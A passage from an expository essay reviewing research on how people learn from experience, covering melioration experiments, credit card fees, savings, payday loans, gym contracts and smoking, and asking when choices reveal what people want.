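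The woman with the late nights had a learning signal that gave tiredness too little weight but still counted it as a harm. In the game with A and B, the immediate payoff favors the button that is worse for the player overall. A player who starts by pressing each button half the time and drifts to pressing only A goes from earning 3.5 points a round to earning 2. An observer who relied on revealed adaptation would conclude that the player wanted A, and might press it on the player's behalf.

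### What people did

Herrnstein and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning 2 cents per press. The wait after one key was always two seconds shorter than after the other, but using that key lengthened the waits after both. Pressing only the quick key earned 67 per cent as much as pressing only the slow one. Nobody found the best strategy, and more than 40 per cent of the players pressed the quick key at least nine times in ten.

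The 1993 experiments show that this depends heavily on how people receive the payoff. Two versions of the game had the same structure as the example with A and B. In one, the tempting option's coin was always worth 0.3 cents more. In the other, every coin was worth one cent, but the tempting option's coin always arrived two seconds sooner. By the second half of the session, people chose the tempting option about 30 per cent of the time when the coins differed in value and almost 80 per cent of the time when the waits differed. During their first session, people had moved toward the best choice in the first version and away from it in the second.

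A likely reason is that the screen showed each coin's value as a number, while people had to judge the waits themselves. One tempting choice in the last ten lowered the better option's coin from 0.90 to 0.84 cents. It lengthened the better option's wait from 4 seconds to 4.4, which is easy to miss.

People also did worse when the effects of a choice were more spread out. In another experiment, with 64 people, payoffs depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. Both groups moved closer to the best choice during the session, but the 6-choice group got closer. Herrnstein and colleagues point out that many bad habits involve a much longer history than 20 choices, and that a single evening at the office hardly affects a marriage.

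People may also have chosen the shorter wait because they were impatient. To test this, the researchers kept the rule for the waits but made every coin that fell cost the player a cent, so people wanted coins to fall slowly. The best strategy was now to choose the quicker coin every time, because that slowed both coins down later, and impatient people should have done well. But when payoffs depended on the last ten choices, people mostly chose the slower coin, 61 per cent of the time if they played this version first and 87 per cent if they played it second. They did slightly better overall than when they were earning coins, though the difference could have been due to chance. Impatience may play a small part, but most people seem to have just compared the two waits in front of them.

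Telling people about the internality only partly corrected their choices. Herrnstein and colleagues gave one group of 12 people no hint. They told a second group that choosing one option repeatedly might speed up or slow down both, and told a third group which option sped both up and which slowed both down. In the last third of the session, the three groups chose the tempting option 86, 73 and 40 per cent of the time. Only three people in the third group came close to the best strategy. Some people who went against the hint said they hadn't fully believed it, or that the payoffs they saw had led them to doubt it. Several people who could state a good rule afterwards had broken it in more than a quarter of their final choices.

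The second group had chosen the tempting option only 58 per cent of the time in the first two-thirds of the session, so experience was making their choices worse. Their early choices are a better guide to what they wanted than their later ones, although Beshears and colleagues would give more weight to choices made after long experience.

### Could the players have known better?

The internality is even harder to notice when payoffs depend on chance. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) had 12 students each make 800 choices that paid either 2 cents or nothing. The tempting option was always 33 percentage points more likely to pay than the other, but the more often a student had recently chosen it, the less likely both options were to pay. Always choosing it would have earned a student $5.33 on average, compared with $10.67 for never choosing it.

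The students earned $7.72 on average and chose the better option 46.4 per cent of the time. Seven clearly favoured the tempting option and three the better one. At least two people improved during the game, but the group as a whole did not. A group of 12 is small, but *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* notes that the tendency has appeared in several decades of similar experiments.

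Many researchers took such results as a sign that people are irrational or impulsive. Sims and colleagues disagree, because the students had to discover the rules. They built a model of an ideal reasoner that starts with many possible rules, in which the chance of winning may depend on up to ten previous choices, and updates the probability of each rule as evidence comes in. They gave the model each student's choices and winnings. For about half of the students, the model calculated after 400 choices that always choosing the tempting option would earn the most.

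This might happen because a player who keeps switching has usually chosen each option about five times in the last ten. At that point the tempting option wins two-thirds of the time and the better one a third, so the tempting option seems clearly superior. The player would have to choose one option many times in a row, and then the other, to see both chances change. Even then, each choice shifts the chances by less than 7 percentage points, and a player who sees only wins and losses might need hundreds of rounds to detect a shift of that size.

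This is a good defence of how the students reasoned from what they saw, but their choices also determined what they saw. The model takes those choices as given, and Sims and colleagues say they don't address whether people explored well. The result also depends on which rules are assigned a high probability at the start. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for people who went against a clear hint, unless they had good reason to distrust it. But learning that the players reasoned well does little to help an observer work out what they want, because their behaviour points to the wrong option either way.

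### One bad try

Players in these games at least keep trying both options. When people can drop an option altogether, a single unlucky result can make them give it up for good, because they tend to repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, and once they drop an option they stop learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

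Suppose an angler can count on catching 4 fish at a lake. A nearby river yields either 10 fish or none, with equal chances, so it averages 5. The angler tries the river and keeps going back as long as the average catch there is above 4. Half of all anglers who follow this rule catch nothing on the first trip and never return. Another eighth catch 10 fish on the first trip and nothing on the next two, which brings their average down to 3.3, so they leave too. Within three trips, 62.5 per cent of the anglers have given up the river for good, although it yields more fish on average than the lake.

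The anglers also tend to underestimate the river. If every angler made three trips regardless of the catch, their estimates would average 5 fish, which is correct. Because the unlucky ones leave early, the estimates average only 3.3. An angler who overrates the river keeps fishing there and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it leaves and gets no more evidence. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias arises even if people only choose an option less often when they think it is worse, since they then collect less of the evidence that could correct them.

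Denrell and March offer this as another explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. Some anglers may hate coming home with nothing, and for them the lake is the right choice. But their trips look the same as those of anglers who were unlucky on the first day. Someone giving up an option after a try or two is therefore weaker evidence of what they want than someone returning to an option many times.

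### Noisy payoffs and rare events

People can also keep sampling both options and still fail to tell which is better. In *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies*, Erev and Barron (2005) analysed repeated choices between two options with immediate feedback and found that highly variable payoffs seem to push people toward choosing at random.

If one button always pays 11 points and the other always pays 10, pressing each once shows which is better. If the better button instead pays 21 points or 1 point with equal chances, it still averages 11, but someone who goes by its latest payoff will prefer it only half the time. Averaging its last nine payoffs is no better, because the average beats 10 only when at least five of the nine are 21s, which also happens half the time.

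A person who relies on a few recent results will therefore look indifferent, or fond of variety, even though they want the extra point. In *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice*, a simulated player who chooses based on memories of past outcomes reproduces the effect of variable payoffs. So the effect doesn't require a change in what the player wants.

Small samples also tend to miss rare events. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned about it by sampling its outcomes. One choice was between 3 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 dollars. Most people who read the odds took the 3 dollars, as if the one-in-five chance of getting nothing were larger than it was. The gamble was more popular among people who had sampled the outcomes, and most of them chose as if that chance were smaller than it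 was. Erev and Barron also find that people give rare events too little weight when they choose repeatedly with feedback.

Here experience led people to the gamble, which has the higher average payoff, at 3.20 dollars. Experience does more harm when the rare event is a serious loss. Suppose a shortcut over a level crossing saves a driver 2 minutes on 95 per cent of days and delays them by an hour on the other 5 per cent. On average, the shortcut adds 1.1 minutes to each trip. Yet after ten trips, about 60 per cent of drivers will never have had to wait. Those drivers will probably use the shortcut more and more, and their experience will give them no reason to stop.

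### What helps people find the best choice

People can learn to choose well despite random outcomes when the odds are the only thing hidden from them. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A re-examination of probability matching and rational choice*, used a task in which one option wins more often than the other. People often split their choices in proportion to the odds. If one option wins 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, someone who splits their choices 70 to 30 wins 58 per cent of rounds, when they could win 70 per cent by always choosing the first. Many people learned to always choose the better option when they had large payments, regular feedback and long training.

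Some evidence suggests that practice and feedback also help when choices affect later payoffs. *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) found that people chose the better long-term option when payoffs varied in size, but meliorated (favored the option with the better immediate return) when payoffs varied in probability. This resembles the difference between coins that vary in value and coins that vary in speed, because a single payoff shows its size but not its probability. People then overcame this tendency after practice without rewards, but they needed around 1,000 rounds and regular feedback comparing their results with the best possible result.

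However, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, gave people feedback on their overall performance in a variant of the same task, and their performance settled below the best possible level. These experiments don't establish how much such feedback helps. People can learn from it that they could do better, but they still have to work out how.

Some feedback leads people to make worse choices. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) also showed players what they would have earned from the other option. This made it much harder for them to find the best long-term choice. In the game with A and B, a player who is sensibly pressing B would see every round that A would have given them 2 more points. This information is accurate and seems relevant, but it draws attention to the very comparison that misleads people.

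A display of what their past choices have done helps people more. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) found that people were better at resisting short-term rewards when they had visual cues that matched the hidden state of the game. In the example, the hidden state is x, and a cue might be a light that moves along a row as x rises. The cue has to be clear. Herrnstein and colleagues showed people an arrow that tracked their recent share of choices, but didn't tell them what moved it. The arrow had little effect. Gureckis and Love (2009) also found, in *Learning in noise*, that random variation in the cues made it much harder to find the best strategy, while random variation in the rewards sometimes helped by encouraging people to explore.

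Part of the difficulty is remembering what has happened. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2022) gave people simple tasks in which the best rule required keeping track of past events. Most people used simpler rules that often earned less. When the computer tracked and organised the events for them, they switched to the best rule, even though it was the most complex.

Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities*, made the later penalty visible by separating it from the immediate reward. The short-term button always gave 10 points and the long-term button always gave 5. Each press also drew on a budget of 150 units, and the session ended when the budget ran out. A press used 1 unit if the last ten presses had all been long-term and 3 units if they had all been short-term. Someone who pressed only the long-term button earned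 750 points, compared with 530 for someone who pressed only the short-term button.

The researchers ran this game with groups of 49 and 48 people, who each played eight sessions. People chose the long-term button more and more, and by the last session most of them chose it most of the time. In the first group, people who chose well tended to know that pressing the short-term button usually raised the cost of a press, but they also tended to think it always did, when in fact the cost stays the same if the press that drops out of the last ten was also short-term. Paying people by the point instead of a fixed fee made no detectable difference to their choices, which suggests that the main obstacle was difficulty understanding the game rather than a lack of motivation. People on the fixed fee ended up knowing more about the rules, perhaps because they felt freer to experiment.

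Players also learned to switch to the short-term button near the end of a session. With fewer than ten units left, the later losses no longer mattered much, and switching at the right moment raised the best possible score from 750 to 765 points. Players were still trying to earn as many points as possible, and had learned when the short-term button would help them do that. An observer might mistake the sudden change for a sign that they had given in to temptation or wanted something new.

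## Credit cards and savings: learning from fees and returns

In the button games, people saw every payoff but not how their earlier choices had changed it. A late fee on a credit card is easier to learn from, because the next statement shows what the cardholder did wrong and what it cost. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2013), Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from 2002 to 2004. The bank charged 30 or 35 dollars for paying late, the same for going over the credit limit, and at least 5 dollars for withdrawing cash.

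### Learning to avoid a fee, then forgetting

New card holders paid about 14 dollars a month in these fees, and about 75 per cent less after four years. The share who paid a late fee in a given month fell from about 27 per cent at the start to 19 per cent after a year and 7 per cent after four years.

Each fee also had a shorter-lived effect. People who had paid a late fee the month before were 40 per cent less likely than the average card holder to pay one this month. This difference shrank over time and had almost disappeared after a year. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people forget 10 to 20 per cent of what they learned from a fee every month. At 10 per cent, they retain about half of it after six months.

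The two results are consistent, although a lesson that fades within a year can't by itself explain a fall that continues for four. A new card holder might have a 27 per cent chance of paying a late fee in any month. After paying one she becomes careful, and the next month her chance is about 16 per cent. A year later she is no more careful than other people who have had their cards as long as she has, but their chance has fallen to 19 per cent, so hers rises only to 19. The fee made her careful for a while, but she was also learning something more lasting, perhaps when the bill is due or how large the fees are. Some people make the lesson permanent by setting up automatic payments. In British card data, those who kept relying on memory after a late fee were just as likely to pay another.

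The cardholder's record over four years is better evidence of whether she minds late payments than the months after a single fee. Late payments creep back in those months, which could make it look as if she had stopped minding them.

Agarwal and colleagues call their findings suggestive because they never observed what card holders knew. People might have paid fewer fees because they stopped using the card, but even those who had paid a fee six months in a row were only 2 per cent less likely to use it the next month. The fees might also have come from unusually busy months, but that would explain the pattern only if exceptionally calm months repeatedly followed bad ones. The best sign of learning is that people who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early.

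However, the learning was narrow, as paying one kind of fee reduced the chance of paying another by only 4 to 10 per cent. People with high incomes also learned more than twice as fast as people with low incomes and forgot more slowly. Even with experience, borrowers still paid a lot in avoidable fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014) estimate that a 2009 American law limiting card fees saved borrowers 1.7 per cent of their average balance each year, and saved those with the lowest credit scores more than 5.5 per cent.

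### Saving more after a good year

A credit card holder who pays late owes a fee, and she will owe another if she pays late again. Last year's investment return is a much less reliable guide to next year's, but people seem to respond to returns in a similar way to fees.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning and Savings Behavior*, studied 401(k) accounts, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. People whose own accounts had earned high or steady returns raised their savings rate more than people whose accounts had done worse. The difference was not explained by changes in income, movements in the whole market, or people reasonably concluding from their returns that they were good investors.

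Suppose two colleagues each have 50,000 dollars and want 100,000 in ten years. One account gains 20 per cent and the other loses 20 per cent, so they now hold 60,000 and 40,000. Without further growth, the first needs to save 4,000 dollars a year and the second 6,000. If they learn from reward, the first will raise her saving by more, even though the second needs to save more.

Many people say they save too little, so a good year may still move them closer to saving what they want, but only because of the market's timing. An observer who saw the first colleague save more and the second hold back might conclude that the first cared more about retirement, when the only difference was how their funds had performed.

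The same tendency appears in Turkey's voluntary pension system. Çitçi, Yanıkkaya and Dede (2025), in *Do Savers Learn from Experience?*, examined savers who contributed every year from 2009 to 2016. When a saver's average monthly return was one percentage point higher, contributions were about 22 per cent higher that year and about 11 per cent higher the year after. A more typical difference of 0.57 points (one standard deviation) would go with a rise of about 13 per cent in the same year.

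Roughly 70 per cent of these savers never changed how their money was divided among funds, so they can't have learned much about their own skill from a good year. From 2013, the state added 25 lira to every 100 that a saver put in, up to a cap, which gave people a reason to contribute regardless of recent returns. Çitçi and colleagues controlled for this policy change and still found that savers' contributions followed their returns. The savers had years of feedback, but it was mostly about the market rather than how much they needed to save.

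### What traders and borrowers learn

Trading experience seems to correct at least one mistake, the endowment effect, which is the tendency to value something more because you own it. If an experimenter hands out mugs and pens at random, about half of the people should prefer the item they didn't get, but far fewer usually swap. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied two real marketplaces and found that people with more trading experience behaved more as standard economics predicts. People who were never subject to the effect might simply trade more, so he also ran an experiment to test this and concluded that experience itself played a significant part.

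The experience may not have taught people much about mugs. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which item you prefer from uncertainty about trading itself, such as a worry that the other person is getting the better deal. They suspected that the second kind was the main cause of people's reluctance to trade. After they made people give up their items in a series of exchanges, the reluctance disappeared in a later test. Like the London commuters, these people had to be pushed into trying the alternative. Other mistakes persist despite long experience. For example, professional dealers in sports cards sometimes value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with a few worse cards added.

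Experience with payday loans seems to improve people's forecasts more than their behaviour. These small loans fall due on the borrower's next payday and typically cost 15 dollars in interest per 100 dollars borrowed for two weeks. Critics say that borrowers get trapped because they don't foresee how often they will borrow again. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked 1,205 borrowers in Indiana how likely they were to take out another loan within eight weeks. The average answer was 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of a comparison group borrowed again in that time. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chances by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average. Experts surveyed beforehand had expected borrowers in general to underestimate their chances by 30 points.

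The experienced borrowers hadn't necessarily learned this from their loans, because a survey of people taking out loans misses anyone who borrowed a few times, disliked it and stopped. But those still borrowing often knew they would continue, and many wished they wouldn't. Fifty-four per cent said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 per cent said they wanted none.

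To test this wish, Allcott and colleagues offered borrowers a choice between cash and a promise of 100 dollars if they stayed free of payday loans for eight weeks. A borrower might expect the promise to cut her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. The promise would be worth 30 dollars to her if she didn't change her behaviour, and 50 dollars if she did, less the difficulty of going without a loan. If she is happy with how she expects to borrow, and doesn't mind risk, its value to her is therefore about 40 dollars. On average, borrowers valued the promise 30 per cent more than this kind of calculation implied, even though they disliked risk, so they were willing to give up money to make themselves borrow less later.

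The loan records alone would not show what people revealed when they chose between cash and the promise. The records would show only steady borrowing by people who understood what they were doing, which looks like strong evidence that they wanted the loans.

### Paying for a gym and not going

Gym members are slow to act on their experience of not going to the gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, analysed the contracts and daily visits of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Those who paid a flat fee of more than 70 dollars a month went about four times a month, so each visit cost them over 17 dollars, compared with 10 dollars on a ten-visit pass. Over a whole membership, they paid an average of 614 dollars more than they would have with passes.

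Gym members who paid a flat fee probably expected to go more often than they did. In a small survey at a shopping mall, people expected to visit their gym 9.5 times the next month, while members in the club records averaged 4.2 visits. A flat fee would make sense at 9.5 visits a month.

Signing up might also make sense for someone who knows they are lazy and wants each visit to feel free, but that doesn't explain why members kept paying after they stopped going. On average, they paid 187 dollars for the 2.3 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. Cancelling took a letter or a trip to the club. People on annual contracts, which ended unless the member renewed, lost nothing on average compared with using passes.

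Gym members rarely switched to another type of contract. A late fee stands out because it is unusual, whereas a gym charges the same amount every month whether the member goes or not. This may be why a $35 late fee changes people's behaviour within weeks and a $70 gym membership often doesn't.

### When choices are poor evidence

Beshears and colleagues give five conditions under which they distrust choices as evidence of people's interests. The monthly gym contract meets two of them, because members stay enrolled by default and the costs and benefits arrive at different times. Defaults can have large effects. When new employees at four American companies had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined after six months. When the company enrolled everyone who didn't object, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan.

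Complexity is a third condition. Employee participation in retirement plans is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds a plan offers. Marketing matters too. Some funds that track the same 500 American companies charge about ten times as much as others, and better service doesn't account for the difference.

The remaining condition is limited personal experience, as with the newer payday borrowers. Other people's experience does little to make up for it. When Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt, their employees lost retirement savings invested in company stock, but workers elsewhere barely reduced their holdings of their own employers' stock.

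Beshears and colleagues give card fees as an example of experience correcting mistakes. The Turkish savers also had experience, but it led them to follow the market. Someone observing a change in behaviour therefore needs to know both whether people have had feedback and whether that feedback was about something their own choices control.

### Is there a rational self to recover?

All of this assumes that people have interests their mistakes conceal. Allcott and colleagues, for example, treat a borrower's long-run preferences as her real ones when they compare policies, a standard they acknowledge is controversial. In their model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing help in some versions.

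The economist Robert Sugden and his coauthors Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux objected to this way of thinking in 2016. In their view, it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that economists need only remove the errors to find out what the agent wants. But psychology offers little reason to believe such an agent exists. Someone could reason perfectly well and still want different things in different settings.

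A borrower may want in March to be free of debt by May, but in April want 200 dollars for her daughter's birthday. If she knows the interest rate and correctly predicted that she would borrow, it is hard to say what error she makes in April. An economist who puts what she wanted in March ahead of what she wants in April is arguably making a moral judgement on her behalf.

Douglas Bernheim, a behavioural welfare economist, replies that his approach doesn't need an inner rational agent. In the framework he developed with Antonio Rangel (2009), the economist first sets aside choices people made because they misunderstood their options. In the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the framework doesn't rank the two.

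This works well for card fees. A woman with money in the bank would presumably never choose to pay an extra 35 dollars to settle the same bill late, so economists can use the framework to call her learning an improvement without assuming that all her preferences are consistent. But her March and April choices do conflict, and neither involves a misunderstanding, so economists can't use the framework to determine whether she should take the loan. Sugden could fairly respond that this leaves out many of the cases where people most want advice. Economists who want to go further have to justify giving one of her choices more weight, and evidence that she predicts her own borrowing accurately doesn't justify it.

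## Smoking: consumption, quitting and what smokers say they want

Smoking is a hard case for the idea that people adapt toward what they want, because most smokers say they want to stop and few manage it in any given year. Many smokers also change their minds several times a day, while the payday borrower's wants change from one month to the next. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes at breakfast may buy another pack at lunch.

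In 2022, about 28.8 million American adults smoked. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67.7 per cent wanted to quit and 53.3 per cent had tried in the past year. Only 8.8 per cent had recently succeeded, meaning they had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. These figures are self-reported, and some smokers may have said they wanted to quit because they felt they should.

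Smokers with different levels of education were about equally likely to want to quit, but not to succeed. Among smokers over 25 who hadn't finished high school, 64.3 per cent wanted to quit and 4.0 per cent succeeded. Among those with a graduate degree, 67.8 per cent wanted to quit and 16.8 per cent succeeded. The less educated group may just have had less help, but someone who inferred wants from consumption would conclude that they liked smoking more. Counselling and medication raise the chance of quitting, but only 38.3 per cent of people who tried to quit used either, and among those without health insurance the figure was 20.4 per cent.

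### A theory in which smokers choose well

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts follow a consistent plan that takes the future into account, though they may not care much about the future.

In their theory, past smoking leaves behind a stock, S, that grows with each cigarette and wears off over time. A simple version is

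S next month = (1 − d) × (S this month + packs smoked this month)

where d is the share that wears off each month. If d is 0.6, a new smoker who gets through 10 packs a month has a stock of 4 after one month and 5.6 after two, and levels off near 6.7. If she then stops, her stock falls to 2.7 after a month and 1.1 after two.

A larger stock makes the next cigarette more appealing but leaves her worse off overall, because her health suffers and the same number of cigarettes satisfies her less. People who meliorate overlook this kind of harm, whereas Becker and Murphy's smoker foresees it. If a pack costs 10 dollars and she expects it to do her 7 dollars' worth of harm later, she buys it only if it is worth at least 17 dollars to her.

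This theory is the strongest form of the premise that people adapt toward what they want. Under it, a teenager who goes from two cigarettes a day to twenty is following the plan she expects to serve her best. The theory also offers an explanation for sudden quitting. Someone who will smoke little next month gains little from keeping up the habit this month, so a strong addiction should end all at once.

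Becker and Murphy are skeptical of smokers who say they want to quit but can't, and compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, such people will change when they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks, and a smoker who fails with one method after another is still looking for that way.

Critics replied that many addicts are miserable, which is odd if they are choosing well. Becker and Murphy answered that people often turn to addictive goods because something else, such as a divorce or a death, has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without those goods.

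### Whether smokers look ahead

The theory predicts that people will smoke less today if they learn that cigarettes will cost more in future. A smoker who expects to cut down in June has less reason to build up her habit in March, and a weaker habit will make it easier to cut down. A smoker who ignored the future would not cut down until the price rose.

Becker and Murphy, with Michael Grossman, tested this in 1994 on American data from 1955 to 1985. They found that cigarette sales were lower in states where prices rose the following year. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) question this evidence in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*. Legislators had passed only 8 of the 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead, so smokers could hardly have known about most of them that early. Prices may simply have risen over the years in the states where smoking was falling anyway. When Gruber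 and Köszegi allowed for a different trend in each state, the result changed sign.

Gruber and Köszegi proposed a better test, using the weeks or months between the passing of a tax increase and the day it takes effect, when smokers can know about the increase but don't yet have to pay it. To measure consumption, they used American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which state how much each mother smoked and cover about 4 million births a year. An announced price rise of 10 per cent was associated with a fall of about 1.8 per cent in mothers' smoking, and a weaker effect remained after the researchers allowed for state trends.

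Sales moved the other way, because people stocked up before the tax rose. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. An observer who saw only the sales figures would have thought that Californians wanted to smoke more.

So at least some smokers look ahead, although women who have just given birth have unusual reasons to think about the future. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

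### Present bias

Looking ahead isn't the same as sticking to a plan. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now, compared with everything that happens later. Gruber and Köszegi write this person's total utility as

U(now) + β × [δU(next month) + δ²U(the month after) + …]

where δ is ordinary patience and β, a number below 1, shrinks the whole future relative to the present. If β is 1, the person is Becker and Murphy's consistent planner.

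A smoker with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 reverses his plans, like the person who planned to invest and backed out on the day. Suppose a cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure now and does 8 units of harm later. He halves the later harm, so a cigarette today is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to him and he smokes it. For a cigarette next month he halves both the pleasure and the harm, which gives 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so he plans to have stopped by then. When next month comes, he does the first calculation again, and he may smoke every day for thirty years while sincerely intending to quit.

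Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and found that it still predicts less smoking when people learn of a future price rise. They couldn't use their data to tell which version was right. If smokers plan consistently, as in the original model, they are doing what is good for them, and the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm to other people. If smokers are present-biased, they are not doing what is good for them, and the tax should also cover the internality, the harm to their later selves.

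Smokers die about 6 years early on average, a loss that Gruber and Köszegi value at 30.45 dollars a pack, roughly 100 times a common estimate of the harm to others. They assumed a mild present bias, with β at 0.9 from one month to the next, so a smoker overlooks about a tenth of this cost, or 3 dollars. The best tax in their model is somewhat lower than that, because smokers who know about their bias already limit their smoking a little. They conclude that the tax should be at least 1 dollar a pack higher than harm to others alone would justify.

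The figure depends on a bias that they assumed rather than measured, and they say they haven't proved that smokers are inconsistent. But they cite evidence that is hard to square with the theory that smokers make consistent plans. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expecting to stop made no visible difference. Five years later, 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, as were 72 per cent of those who had expected to carry on.

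More records of what smokers do won't necessarily show whether it serves them, so economists tried measuring something else.

### Cigarette taxes and happiness

A cigarette tax makes a consistent planner worse off, because she either pays more or gives up a cigarette that was worth its price to her. But it could make a present-biased smoker better off by helping him carry out his repeated plans to smoke less. Both smoke less when cigarettes are taxed, so telling them apart requires finding out how they feel.

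*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) uses surveys that ask people how happy they are. Because a tax changes who still smokes, comparing actual smokers would have been misleading, so the researchers compared people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke with people who were unlikely to. In both the United States and Canada, higher taxes made likely smokers happier relative to everyone else. The American data cover about 36,000 people between 1973 and 1998. According to the World Database of Happiness, higher taxes there mainly reduced the number of likely smokers who were unhappy and hardly changed the number who were very happy.

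*Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2016) found that tobacco taxes in Britain also raised smokers' wellbeing. It found no evidence that the ban on smoking in public places did so. The ban may have done less to help people quit, or made smoking less pleasant for those who carried on.

These results count against Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts would be unhappier without the addictive good. But the results are averages over people who probably smoke, and a tax can hurt committed smokers while helping wavering ones. A state that raises its tax may also help smokers in other ways at the same time. Even if the tax does help, present bias may not be the reason, because a tax would also help people who crave cigarettes more than they enjoy them.

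### Wanting more without liking more

The present-biased smoker enjoys his cigarette and neglects what comes after. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think that a drug can make people want it more and more without giving them any more pleasure, which they call incentive sensitisation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence since they proposed the theory in 1993.

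According to the theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a lighter or a particular bar. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pull toward a reward, not the enjoyment of it. The stronger reaction can last for years after someone quits, so an ex-smoker long past withdrawal may still feel a sudden urge to smoke. The urge also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically crave a cigarette only toward the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to have one.

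The clearest evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from animals. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never went after food, but they still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In other experiments, researchers stimulated a part of the brain connected with the dopamine system whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it mild electric shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

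Nobody can run these experiments on people, but some human evidence is consistent with their results. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate the taste of milkshakes as highly as anyone else. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take Parkinson's drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

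Most of the direct evidence that repeated drug use sensitises the brain comes from rodents. The human evidence relies more on brain scans and covers cocaine, opioids and alcohol more than nicotine, so applying the theory to cigarettes takes some inference. Robinson and Berridge also don't think the theory describes everyone who uses a drug. Many people may never become sensitised, and others smoke or drink to fit in or to relieve distress.

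If they are right about some smokers, craving is a learning signal that no longer tracks either pleasure or health. In the earlier examples, the signal at least tracked something good for the person, such as the taste of butter. A smoker who follows a sensitised craving could go from ten cigarettes a day to twenty without enjoying the day any more. An observer could discover this only by asking her separately how much she wanted each cigarette and how much she liked it.

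Some researchers object that addicts do choose, since they respond to prices and threats and often hold off for a while. Robinson and Berridge accept this but say that an urge can eventually lead to relapse without being irresistible. Suppose someone who has just quit feels ten urges a day and has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one. Her chance of getting through a week is just under a half (0.99^70), even though almost all her choices would show a preference for not smoking. Gruber and Köszegi cite figures showing that 54 per cent of serious attempts to quit fail within a week.

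### Staking money on quitting

Nicotine gum makes quitting less unpleasant, so even a smoker who expects to follow her own plan might buy it. A penalty for smoking just makes smoking worse, so a smoker has reason to pay for one only if she expects to give in later.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a financial penalty for failing to quit in a trial of 2,000 smokers in the Philippines, all of whom wanted to quit. Smokers could put money into a savings account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity.

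Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up. Smokers who received it, whether or not they signed up, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group. If the offer had no effect on those who turned it down, the whole difference came from the 11 per cent, and signing up raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. The effect was still there at 12 months, six months after they had got their money back or lost it. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Accounts and Quitting Smoking in the Philippines*, the offer increased quitting by over 35 per cent. The trial offered other smokers cards meant to help them manage cravings. Almost all of them accepted the cards, which had no effect.

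Like the payday borrowers who gave up money to make themselves borrow less, the people who signed up gave unusually good evidence of what they wanted. Yet 66 per cent of them failed to quit, and someone who looked only at their smoking would have concluded that they preferred cigarettes.

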